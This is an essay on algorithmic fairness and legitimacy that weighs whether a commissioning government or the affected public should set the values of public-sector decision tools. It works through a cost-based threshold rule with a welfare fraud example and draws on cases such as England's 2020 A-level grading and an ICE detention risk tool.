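# Whose values an automated decision system should serve when the affected public and the commissioning government disagree

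## How value choices enter a decision tool, and who could make them

Governments increasingly use software to make decisions about individual people, or to help officials make them. Such a decision tool may settle a case, score each person or rank people by priority. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe agencies in North America that use these tools to choose which homeless people get housing and which pupils get extra help at school. Each tool contains choices that cannot be settled with data alone: its goal, the weights in its score, the threshold above which officials act on a case, its measure of fairness and the purposes it may serve. These choices make up the tool's normative specification. The people a tool scores sometimes reject the specification their government has chosen, and the two sides then disagree about whose values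 the tool should serve.

A welfare office that receives more applications than its staff can check might order a tool to select which ones to investigate for fraud. The office is the commissioning government, the public body that orders the tool and answers for its use. The builder could be a company, a research group or an in-house team. The affected people are the applicants and anyone else whose life the decisions directly change, such as the children in an applicant's household. The wider public is everyone who lives under that government and pays for the benefits, most of whom the tool will never score.

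Britain has a close counterpart. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that identifies benefit claims for review, and that staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department had stated that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, since a review is not yet a fraud investigation. How much this difference matters to a claimant depends on what a review involves, which the department also chooses.

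### Where the values enter

The first choice is whether to build a tool at all. The Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, which recommended how to oversee local government tools, lists questions that a resident might ask about an imaginary tool for placing pupils in high schools. One is what the agency wants, such as shorter journeys, a mix of races or incomes, or a balance of strong and weak pupils. Another is whether an algorithm is the right way to get it. The welfare office could instead check applications at random, hire more staff, or write a simpler form that produces fewer mistakes. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects to the habit of treating the budget for assistance as fixed and asking only how to ration it. Data and models also cost money, and under certain conditions an agency does more good by spending that money on reaching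 more people, even if it then identifies the neediest a little less well.

If the office goes ahead, it must choose an outcome to predict. This could be proven fraud, any overpayment, or any error, including payments below what the law allows. A tool trained on underpayments would send money to claimants. A savings target gives the office a reason to look for overpayments instead, and the British department committed in its answer to Parliament to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt activity by the end of 2030–31.

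The outcome a builder can measure is often a stand-in for the one that matters. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child welfare department uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible maltreatment. According to *AI Mismatches* (2025), the tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Public authorities decide whether a child enters foster care, so the tool predicts what officials will do, which may or may not reflect harm to the child. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe a health-care algorithm that used a patient's expected costs as a proxy for need. Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm understated their need. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*,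 want agencies to put questions of this kind in writing while they are still deciding whether and how to build a tool.

Value choices also enter through the records that the builder treats as the truth. A welfare office knows of fraud only where its investigators looked. If they looked hardest in one district, the data will show more fraud there, and the tool will send them back. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this problem label bias. Their example is arrests for minor drug use, which American police make at different rates among black and white people who commit the same offence. They see no easy solution, though builders sometimes switch to an outcome less affected by it, such as arrests for violent crime. The welfare office could get cleaner records by investigating a random sample of applicants, but it would then be investigating people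 it has no grounds to suspect, and some of them would reasonably object.

In a simple points system, officials assign weights by hand. In a machine-learning model, the fitting procedure sets them, but somebody still decides which factors the model may use, and these may include an applicant's nationality or postcode. Weights can also divide scarce goods between groups. Moon and Guha compare a strict ranking, which serves the top category fully before the next one gets anything, with a scheme that gives each category a fixed share. If 60 places in supported housing are divided among three categories of 50, 50 and 100 people, strict ranking gives everyone in the top category a place, people in the middle category a 20% chance, and the last hundred nothing. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chances are 60%, 36% and 12%. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking the ratio between different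 groups' chances can grow without limit as places run short. A budget cut can therefore change how unequal a tool's outcomes are even if its code stays the same.

Someone must also choose how to measure the tool's fairness. Some measures forbid the tool to use traits such as race or sex, some require equal error rates across groups, and others require a given score to mean the same risk in every group. When groups differ in their underlying rates of the predicted outcome, a tool generally cannot satisfy both of the last two requirements, so whoever chooses the measure also decides which inequality people will face.

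The last choice is what officials do with a score. In Allegheny County, hotline workers see it when they decide whether to investigate a report, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest-scoring cases. The same county's Hello Baby model sorts families into three tiers of support services, so a high score there leads to an offer of help. A welfare applicant selected by a tool might get a phone call about a missing payslip or have payments stopped for two months. Written rules don't fully settle what happens, because officials respond to scores differently. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where, after risk scores were introduced, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. White defendants gained more as a result, without any greater bias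 in the scores themselves.

### The threshold rule

The threshold is the easiest of these choices to write down exactly. Suppose that the tool's scores are calibrated, so that 30% of applications with a score of 0.3, for example, are fraudulent. Let p be the probability that an application is fraudulent. Let C_FP be the loss that someone assigns to a false positive, where the office investigates an honest applicant, and C_FN the loss they assign to a false negative, where it misses a fraud.

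Investigating the application carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the applicant is honest with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone carries an expected cost of p × C_FN. Investigation is the cheaper course when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and a little rearrangement gives the rule: select the case when

**p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

The cost-based approach to classification goes back to work such as *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008), which set out this derivation. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The general version by Corbett-Davies and Goel also includes the value of correct decisions. In that version, C_FP is the full difference in value between treating an honest person rightly and wrongly, and C_FN is the same difference for someone committing fraud.

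Suppose the office receives 1,000 applications. The tool gives 700 of them a probability of 0.05, 200 a probability of 0.3, 70 a probability of 0.6, and 30 a probability of 0.9. On average, 164 are fraudulent. A government that thinks a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful investigation sets the threshold at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Claimants who think a wrongful investigation is four times as bad as a miss set it at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The table also includes a threshold of 0.5, for someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. Its last two columns give each side's weighted total of errors, with a weight of 1 for the error that side considers less serious and 4 for the other.

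| Threshold | Investigated | Wrongly investigated | Frauds missed | Total cost, government's ratio | Total cost, claimants' ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 300 | 171 | 35 | 311 | 719 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 31 | 95 | 411 | 219 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 3 | 137 | 551 | 149 |

Each side's threshold is the best of the three by its own count and the worst by the other side's. Both sides have calculated correctly, and they may agree on every probability. The threshold in the middle row produces the fewest errors, 126, but that is a reason to choose it only for someone who thinks the two kinds of error are equally bad. An inattentive builder will also end up with this threshold because, as Ling and Sheng point out, conventional classifiers use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

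Better prediction helps, but it does not settle the disagreement. Suppose an improved tool separates the 200 applications scored 0.3 into 100 scored 0.1 and 100 scored 0.5. At the government's threshold, the office would then investigate 200 people, and the number investigated wrongly would fall from 171 to 81. Every side should welcome this large gain for honest applicants. But claimants would still select only 30 people for investigation, so the parties would disagree about the other 170. They would agree about everyone only if every score were 0 or 1.

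The exact ratio, however, does not always matter. With the original scores, anyone who thinks a miss is between about 2.3 and 19 times as bad as a wrongful investigation will select the same 300 people. A government and its critics might disagree sharply within that range and still agree on whom to select.

Because the costs are applied after the prediction, different people can supply each. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) notes that users of calibrated predictors can add the costs afterwards, and Elkan recommends training a model on the data as given and computing the decisions separately. A builder can therefore hand over probabilities and let the office, a legislature, or a panel of claimants set the cost ratio. Technical researchers seldom discuss which of these should set it. Ling and Sheng note that researchers usually assume the costs to be "given and known".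 *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for machine learning and actuarial work, states as a matter of course that missing a fraud typically costs much more than wrongly predicting one. That may be true of an insurer's accounts, but a tenant who misses the rent while the office investigates would weigh the two errors differently.

Many offices have never stated how bad they consider a miss relative to a wrongful investigation, but the ratio can often be inferred from what they do. Bakalar and colleagues show that if the least suspicious person an office selects has probability p, the office acts as though a miss were (1 − p)/p times as bad as a wrongful investigation. An office that investigated everybody down to the 0.05 group would be treating a miss as 19 times as bad. Staffing can set this ratio without anyone noticing. If the office has investigators for exactly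 100 cases, it takes those at 0.6 and above, and acts as though a miss were between 0.7 and 2.3 times as bad. The inference needs care here because the office may simply have run out of money, although the size of the team was also a decision.

The rule has limits, most of which Corbett-Davies and Goel list. It assumes that an error does the same harm whoever suffers it, but a stopped payment hurts a parent without savings far more than someone whose partner has a job. It also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about averages, and that one person's case has no effect on another's. Where these assumptions fail, the right threshold may differ between people, and there are more value choices to make.

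### Who bears the errors

Bakalar and colleagues introduce the threshold with a doctor deciding whether to give chemotherapy. The patient suffers from either error, needless treatment or an untreated cancer. In their next example, a spam filter, wrongly blocking a message hurts the person who published it, while missing spam annoys the readers, so the two groups want different filters out of self-interest. Welfare fraud detection looks more like the spam case, because a false positive harms an honest applicant, while everyone who pays into the fund shares the cost of a false negative.

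This is why the affected people and the wider public need separate names. Their attitudes also differ. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports an American survey in which welfare claimants were on average more averse than non-claimants to AI welfare decisions in all 36 trade-offs between speed and accuracy. But claimants may not always want the high threshold, because they depend on the fund and fraud can turn voters against it. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that victims of violent crime mostly know the offender, so a detained defendant's community bears much of the harm of detention and also gets much of the benefit. Where that holds, both kinds of error can hurt the affected people, who may weigh them much as the wider public does.

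Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat both public agencies and builders as agents of the public who may pursue their own interests in secret. They distinguish "decision-subjects" from the public at large, while noting that decision-subjects are part of that public. They propose treating the pattern of errors as a warning sign. If a tool errs far more in one direction, or far more against one group, the decision-maker should have to disclose more or justify the pattern. At the 0.2 threshold, wrongful investigations outnumber missed frauds by nearly five to one, which would be enough to start such an inquiry. The figures alone could not settle it, because an office that faithfully followed its voters and an office that wanted impressive enforcement statistics might produce the same ones.

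Sometimes nobody with authority has chosen the values, because traditional bureaucracies rarely state theirs in advance. Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that administrators find out how they rank competing values only by choosing between concrete policies. Software needs the ranking beforehand. If officials cannot supply one, the task falls to technologists, who lack the authority for it and may choose whatever ranking is technically convenient. Lindblom's point suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask people to choose between concrete outcomes. Few people could say offhand how many wrongful investigations are as bad as one missed fraud, but many could say which row of the table above they would rather live under.

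### Justice, popularity and the right to decide

Suppose the office adopts a threshold of 0.2. A critic may call it unjust because catching 129 frauds does not justify 171 wrongful investigations. A pollster may find that most residents like it. A lawyer or philosopher may ask whether the office had any right to set it, or whether the builder did so without telling anyone. Whether the threshold is just, whether it is popular and whether the right people set it are separate questions. Evidence on one rarely answers another, since a majority can support an unjust threshold and a contractor with no mandate can choose an excellent one.

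In political philosophy, legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others must live with. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticize writers on automated decisions for repeatedly confusing it with public acceptance, or with fairness, accuracy and efficiency. To show that public acceptance is different, they point to firms such as Enron and Volkswagen, which had good reputations until their misconduct came out. To show that fairness, accuracy and efficiency are different too, they give the example of managing a friend's money. Even if you are much better at it than your friend, and scrupulous and kind about it, you have no right to take over the account.

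Some theorists disagree, holding that power is legitimate if it secures the right ends as well as any feasible alternative would. A tool that reliably did justice would then need nothing more to be legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that the friend could still complain that the decision was not yours to make. The example is persuasive in showing that competence alone confers no right to decide. It is less helpful in showing who has that right when some of the money belongs to other people, as in a welfare fund. Philosophers have tried to base the right on consent, on reasons that all citizens could share, and on democratic authorisation, and the commissioning government usually claims the last of these.

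The separation is not complete either. If the legislature authorised the office to investigate fairly and it investigates unfairly, it exceeds its authority, so the injustice undermines its right to act. Automation can also give power to people whom nobody authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt cite COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. It gave a private company, Northpointe, influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

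### Objecting to the setting, objecting to the tool

COMPAS also shows how easily an argument about a tool's settings can displace an argument about the tool itself. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones, and people debated for years which error rates should be equal. Narayanan asks the reader to imagine that the journalists had found no disparity. Plenty of people would still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed and may never commit. Adjusting the error rates would not answer that objection, because it concerns what the state owes every defendant.

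In the welfare office, the two kinds of disagreement can look alike from outside. A claimant who thinks a wrongful investigation is more than nine times as bad as a missed fraud wants a threshold above 0.9, at which the tool selects nobody. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson reached a similar conclusion from a survey, reported by Narayanan, that asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents valued liberty so highly that, by the researchers' reckoning, no existing risk tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. This kind of disagreement is about how bad each error is, and in principle a much better predictor would end it. Someone who thinks it wrong to single out a poor person because of a statistic is not weighing one error against the other, and would refuse the better predictor as well.

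This difference affects what the office should ask. A questionnaire about where to set the threshold accurately records the first claimant's view as a very high number. The second claimant would either leave the form blank or enter 0.99 and wrongly appear to want a tool with that threshold.

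## The government's claim to set the values

A commissioning government can trace its authority over a decision tool to the voters. They elect a legislature, which passes a statute giving an agency a task and some powers. The agency then decides which values the tool should serve and instructs a builder. Voters who dislike the result can elect new politicians, who can replace the officials or change the statute. A welfare office that sets a threshold of 0.2 therefore acts on an instruction from the whole electorate. Neither a brilliant consultant nor a well-organised group of claimants has such an instruction.

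Claimants are voters too, so on this view they have already had their say, and giving them more would take influence from everyone else. In a state with a million voters, 10,000 of whom claim the benefit, one vote each gives claimants 1% of the influence over the threshold. If a ballot of claimants counted for half of the decision and a general ballot for the other half, each claimant would have 101 times the influence of any other voter, and the 99% of voters who do not claim the benefit would have slightly less than half of the total. Those voters also have interests at stake, since they pay into the fund and some of them will need it later. Giving affected people extra influence would also help groups that supporters of the idea may not have in mind. For example, a tax office that scores companies for audit affects those companies most, but that is not a good reason to let them help set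 the audit threshold.

This argument is weaker for people who have no vote. Decision tools score children, foreign nationals and prisoners, most of whom cannot vote in the election that is supposed to authorise the tool. The argument is also weaker for a small minority that is outvoted every time. Claimants who make up 1% of the electorate can win only if other people take up their cause. Some theorists conclude that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, though this principle has its own difficulties.

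### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt think an agency that already holds legitimate power does not have to justify that power again whenever it buys software. They think new justification is necessary when a tool brings in a new decision-maker, such as a vendor, or changes the kind of power an existing one holds. They look for that justification in the main theories of what gives a state the right to rule.

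Consent is the most familiar ground for legitimacy. Someone who freely lets another person decide for them is still exercising their own freedom. But consent must be informed and voluntary, and consent to decision tools is often neither. Claimants often do not know that a tool exists. Even a good explanation of the model would leave out what data went into it and how the office uses the scores. Claimants also cannot take their application elsewhere, just as a defendant cannot choose a court that does not use risk scores. A parent might find a school that does not use an admissions algorithm, but it may be too far away. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor people have the fewest alternatives, so if consent were the test, they would be the most likely to be subject to illegitimate tools. Stone and Mittelstadt would rely on consent only for services that people can reasonably do without.

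Public reason, an idea developed by the philosopher John Rawls, requires that the basic rules of political life rest on reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject, such as equal political rights, and not on one group's religion or philosophy. It does not require anyone's actual agreement. In 2018 Reuben Binns proposed applying it to disputes between those who run automated systems and the people subject to the systems' decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls designed it for constitutional questions, which shared reasons can settle. Setting a threshold for pretrial detention is different because it requires judging what jail does to a person's job, health and family, and how much a further crime would harm the community. Reasonable people disagree about all of this. Shared reasons can rule out a threshold chosen to punish a religious minority, but they still permit a wide range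 of others. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public reason may settle more where a system has become part of society's basic structure, or where the affected people already share many beliefs, as members of one profession might.

Stone and Mittelstadt are "cautiously optimistic" about democratic authorisation because it works even when disagreement persists. It gives each citizen equal influence over decisions that bind them all, so nobody is merely subject to someone else's will. They answer three objections. Millions of people cannot vote on every tool, but they can elect representatives on clear platforms and contest what those representatives do. The public does not have to settle technical questions, because legislatures could regulate decision tools as they do insurers, which they license and forbid to discriminate without setting anyone's premium. Money and education give some citizens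 more influence than others, but they reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can still confer some.

The comparison with insurance does not settle who should set the threshold. If experts may set it as a technical detail, they will decide how many wrongful investigations are as bad as one missed fraud. Yet Stone and Mittelstadt use the trade-off between false positives and false negatives as their example of a question that divides reasonable people. Their solution works only if elected officials keep that choice and leave the rest to experts. *The urban right to AI* (2026) divides these decisions in about the right way. It proposes giving residents power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and letting experts work within them.

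### Himmelreich's objection to wider participation

Many writers want more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues that they are mistaken. He denies that AI creates a new demand for legitimation. Power needs democratic backing when, for example, it is coercive or pervades people's lives, but AI always operates inside an institution that already has such power. A court that uses a risk score when deciding whether to detain someone is still exercising a power it already had. New participatory bodies would therefore duplicate the work of existing ones. Taking part would also require resources such as time, money and the freedom to organise, which the worst-off people lack, so participants would be unrepresentative.

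Himmelreich also thinks that popular participation is morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Ting-an Lin (2024) explains that Himmelreich mostly has voting and similar procedures in mind. These procedures are morally neutral and treat everyone as formally equal, so a majority can use them to make a minority's situation worse. Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

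Stone and Mittelstadt reply that if a vendor now helps to decide who goes to jail, defendants are under the power of somebody new, even if the state coerces people no more than before. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) starts from the political theorist Iris Marion Young's view that people are dominated when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no influence in return. The paper cites research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often develop such tools within their own discretion, without a policy decision by the government. Citizens therefore have no part in these decisions, even indirectly.

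They also concede that a tool ordered by a democratically elected government does not dominate the citizens it scores, since at least some of those citizens had an indirect part in ordering it. They argue that such a tool may still be oppressive if it reinforces harmful stereotypes or if nobody gave due weight to the views of the people it affects. This objection is about how the government used its authority, and a government could accept it without giving up the final decision.

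On cost, *The urban right to AI* points out that cities already pay to consult residents about physical infrastructure, and that a harmful tool is expensive to fix. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants, but they admit that many people on unemployment benefits cannot work, so could not do this work either and would have to be represented another way. On the charge of duplication, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) notes in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that a statute can give a deliberative body its mandate, with a fixed purpose and an end date, so the body works for parliament more than against it. Such a body needs competing experts, though, or the experts will capture it. Lin is less confident about the existing institutions, citing American research that found policy responds more to industry and the richest citizens than to the working and middle classes.

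The two sides are closer than this suggests. Stone and Mittelstadt support Himmelreich's suggestion to work through existing legislatures and regulators. Much of the remaining dispute is factual and concerns whether those institutions make the value choices in decision tools or leave them to someone else.

### From the statute to the software

Statutes seldom contain weights or thresholds. An agency can still have democratic authority to set them, because legislatures leave such details to agencies on purpose. Agencies have more specialised staff and can correct a mistake without a new law. If an agency uses its discretion and gives reasons, voters can still find out who decided and complain to the right people. This is harder when the agency does not notice that it has a decision to make.

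In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) describe a 2002 case in which the US Department of Agriculture used a system to search food-stamp purchase records for signs of fraud. Based on its results, the department disqualified several grocery stores that served Muslim East African communities. The system had flagged large purchases made minutes apart, totals in even dollars, and households that spent a great deal at a small shop. A local reporter found ordinary explanations. Women shopped in groups of two or three, often without a car, and ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. A family might spend $150 on a whole goat and freeze it. A ban on fraud does not settle whether an agency should use one model for all shoppers or separate models for groups with different habits. Mulligan and Bamberger regard this choice as a policy decision. The department did not treat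 it as one, and as a result families lost a place to buy food that met their religious requirements.

Government agencies often buy automated decision systems from vendors. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied how American cities buy AI, quote a senator's 2023 statement that over half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors. Experts put the share higher in state and local government. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies buy such tools much as they buy other goods. Procurement rules are meant to secure a good price and fair competition between bidders. Federal law exempts contracts from the requirement that agencies publish proposed rules and take comments on them, and generally only a losing bidder has standing to challenge the purchase in court. The vendor then chooses the training data, the thresholds, and the balance between false positives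 and false negatives. A claimant who wants to object to these choices may find no official who can explain them.

Wisconsin's purchase of COMPAS, the risk tool discussed earlier, is an extreme example of this. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a COMPAS score, objected to its use of gender, among other things. His case went to the state's supreme court without any court establishing how the software took gender into account. The state said the tool compared each offender with others of the same gender. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case in 2017, the federal government agreed that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question" but advised the justices not to take the case, partly because nobody could tell what COMPAS did with gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no record that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the tool's use of gender. The state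 also had not checked the tool's predictions on its own population, although a report had told it to.

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programs with 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would recognise success. Officials may have discussed these questions, but without a record, voters cannot hold them to what they decided.

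Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat these design choices as policymaking, with expert advice, stated reasons and public involvement. For the expertise, they looked to central teams such as 18F, a federal group of technologists that the Trump administration closed in 2025. Better rules for tenders would still not cover some tools. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that may bypass the usual bidding process.

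Even an agency that makes every choice itself may not choose what its voters wanted. Cofone and Strandburg treat agencies as the public's agents and call this a principal-agent problem, because the public cannot fully observe what agencies do. It sees the tool's outputs but seldom the compromises behind them, so an official can put less effort into quality, or pick a convenient stand-in for the outcome that matters, and leave others to bear the consequences. Officials also have reason to fear some errors more than others. Newspapers will report a crime by a released defendant, but a harmless person's needless month in jail attracts little attention.

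The welfare office example shows how this can change a threshold. Suppose the legislature considers a missed fraud and a wrongful investigation equally bad, which means a threshold of 0.5. The head of the office expects to lose the job over a missed fraud that reaches the papers, and therefore treats a miss as four times as bad as a wrongful investigation and sets the threshold at 0.2. Wrongful investigations rise from 31 to 171, but the office can present the change as a success because it catches 129 frauds instead of 69. Unless the office publishes its threshold, or enough data to work it out, voters will probably not discover that it has replaced the legislature's ratio with its own.

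Officials often say that publishing the threshold would help fraudsters stay below it. This may be true, but Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure exposes the agency to embarrassment, liability and lost discretion, while other people get most of the benefits. The agency will therefore favour secrecy even when secrecy is bad for the public. They suggest that agencies could disclose some information only to an oversight body, but acknowledge that making such a body accountable is itself difficult. Their argument cannot establish how many officials act on these incentives, but it weakens the government's claim, because voters can make little use of their power to remove officials if they cannot see what those officials chose.

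### England's exam grades in 2020

England's 2020 A-level grading tool lasted only four days, even though it followed a minister's direction and a public consultation. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend, when the pandemic closed schools in March 2020. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, formally directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar, as far as possible, to that of earlier years. In April Ofqual consulted the public for two weeks. It received more than 12,000 responses and reported that most respondents supported its main aims.

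Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual then replaced the teachers' grades with grades from a model. The model predicted a spread of grades for the group from the school's recent results in that subject, adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned those grades in the order of the ranking. A gifted pupil at a school with a weak record could get no higher than the top grade in that spread. Groups of about five pupils or fewer kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous, and groups of up to about fifteen got a mixture of teachers' and model grades. The exception had a sound technical reason, since the statistics for very small groups were too poor to use, but small groups were more common in private schools. The share of grades at A or A*, the two highest, rose by 4.7 percentage points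 at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

The results came out on 13 August. In England, 39.1% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's grade and 2.2% were higher. Students protested outside the education department. Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme two days before the results. On 17 August Ofqual and the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades, except where the calculated grade was higher.

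The minister's direction had fixed a national total without settling which pupils would lose out in reaching it. The consultation did little to settle this either, since a respondent in April could support steady standards without knowing who those pupils would be, and Ofqual published the full details of its model only on results day. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, later told MPs that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept such a scheme.

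The reversal did not prove that the students were right or that the government's claim had failed this test. After it, about 38% of A-level grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. Universities had to find room for thousands of extra students, and applicants from other years had to compete with people who had much higher grades. The direction had protected these groups, and nobody marched on their behalf. A government that speaks for everyone is supposed to consider such people when a visible group is angry.

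The students could not rely on voting. Many had been too young to vote in the general election of December 2019, and the next one was years away. They won through protest and publicity, which are also ordinary parts of democratic politics. The removal of those responsible was uneven. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned within days, and the prime minister removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but Williamson, who had given the direction, stayed in office for another year.

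### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

In the American case, by contrast, the government made a tool harsher through a change that few people could see. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport. By law, it "may" detain or release most of them while their cases continue. From about 2013, its officers used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which scored each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding. The tool then recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor, and officers made the final decision.

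In 2017 ICE edited the software so that it still calculated scores but could no longer recommend release, however low the score. Reuters reported the change in June 2018. In effect, the tool now had a threshold of zero for detention. By the threshold rule, such a threshold is right only for someone who thinks that locking up a person who poses no danger does no harm.

The New York Civil Liberties Union, which obtained ICE's records, found that ICE's New York office released about 47% of people the tool rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019. These figures come from one office and from an organisation that was suing it. They also don't show how much of the drop the software caused, because ICE's leaders were demanding stricter enforcement at the same time, and officers might have detained nearly everyone whatever the tool recommended.

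ICE could claim a mandate for stopping its risk tool from recommending release. Donald Trump had campaigned on tougher immigration enforcement and signed orders to that effect in his first week as president, and the statute left the choice between detention and release to the executive. But Congress had not changed the law, and ICE had not announced the change to the tool. People who had voted for stricter enforcement had no chance to say whether they wanted this change, and opponents could not object to it until journalists found out. The detainees were not citizens and could not vote, so the argument that affected people have already had their say did not apply to them.

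The Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defenders' group, brought a class action in February 2020. They argued that the New York office had adopted a policy of refusing release to almost everyone, although the law required an individual decision in each case. Later that year a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, found that they were likely to succeed and ordered the office to stop applying such a policy while the case continued. The order both limited and enforced the chain of authorisation, because it held the agency to the conditions attached to its powers.

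### When an official may depart from a mandate

ICE's officers could still release people, even when the tool and their superiors pointed towards detention. In a 1992 essay, *Democratic Legitimacy and Official Discretion*, the Harvard political philosopher Arthur Applbaum asked when officials who disagree with a lawful mandate may use such discretion to pursue a different policy.

A common answer is that officials who disagree with a policy should obey or resign. A good reason for this is that if each official followed a private view of good policy, a claimant's treatment would depend on which official opened the file, and no voter chose that official's views. This would be true even if the public sympathized with the official.

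But "obey or resign" assumes that the mandate is complete and comes from someone entitled to give it. With decision tools, often neither is true. Ofqual's governing statute required it to "have regard" to the minister's direction, which is weaker than a duty to carry it out. Ofqual could have told him in June that his target would do the most harm to able pupils in large groups at schools with weak records, and asked whether he still wanted it. That would have returned the choice to an elected politician. Quietly loosening the model to spare those pupils would have been much harder to defend, even if the grades were fairer, because neither the minister nor the public could have objected to a change they didn't know about.

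An official who believes an instruction exceeds the law has a stronger case for disobeying it than one who only thinks it unwise, because obeying an unlawful instruction would take the agency outside the authority the legislature gave it. ICE officers who considered each case individually were doing what the plaintiffs said the law required, whatever their superiors preferred.

Software makes such departures harder. Mulligan and Bamberger observe that machine-learning systems often replace the discretion of front-line staff, and even a tool that only advises can make discretion riskier to use. Before 2017, an ICE officer who released a low-risk person could often point to the tool's recommendation. Afterwards, the officer had the same legal power to release, but if the person disappeared or committed a crime, the file would show that the tool had not recommended it.

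## The affected people's claim to a say

Officials can use their discretion to spare some of the people a tool scores, but those people have no control over whether officials do so. Many democratic theorists and some writers on AI think that people in this position should share with the commissioning government in setting the normative specification. They give several reasons, which support different kinds of say.

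### Reasons for including them

The most practical argument for giving affected people a say assumes that they know things relevant to the specification that the agency does not, and that asking them is a sensible way to find out. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who will live with an AI system can give its developers information that improves it. One of the paper's models is town planning in Japan, where residents take part as experts on their own communities. The food-stamp case supports this argument. Any regular customer of the disqualified grocery stores could have told the Department of Agriculture why a family might spend $150 on meat in one visit.

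Claimants' knowledge of claiming is a good reason to ask them, but a weaker reason to give them a vote. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They think experts should gain influence only by persuading others with good reasons. Claimants are experts on claiming, so the same rule should apply to them. An office could also learn much of what they know by hiring former claimants.

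Another reason is that claimants suffer the harm from the office's errors. A wrongful investigation may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent, while the official who chose the threshold loses nothing. The argument assumes that people give too little weight to harm that falls on others, and that giving those harmed a say would correct this. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, finds a basic intuition behind the principle, that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. But if the harm is the whole complaint, compensation might answer it. An office that owed £500 to everyone it wrongly investigated would pay £85,500 at the threshold of 0.2 and £1,500 at 0.8, which would give it a reason of its own to be careful without giving claimants a vote. Somebody would still have to set the amount, however, and the office would prefer a lower one.

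According to the argument from domination, even when an office makes few mistakes, claimants are unfree as long as it can change its settings at will and they can neither contest those settings nor go elsewhere. Suppose an office has kept its threshold at 0.5 for ten years and nobody objects. It could still change the threshold to 0.2 tomorrow, and claimants who know this have reason to keep on good terms with the office. Political philosophers called neo-republicans defend democracy as a protection against such power. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2017), in *Freedom as Non-domination and Democratic Inclusion*, point out that neo-republicans have said much less about whom democracy must include to provide this protection. A right to demand reasons and to have an independent body overturn a bad setting might protect claimants well enough without giving them a share in setting the threshold.

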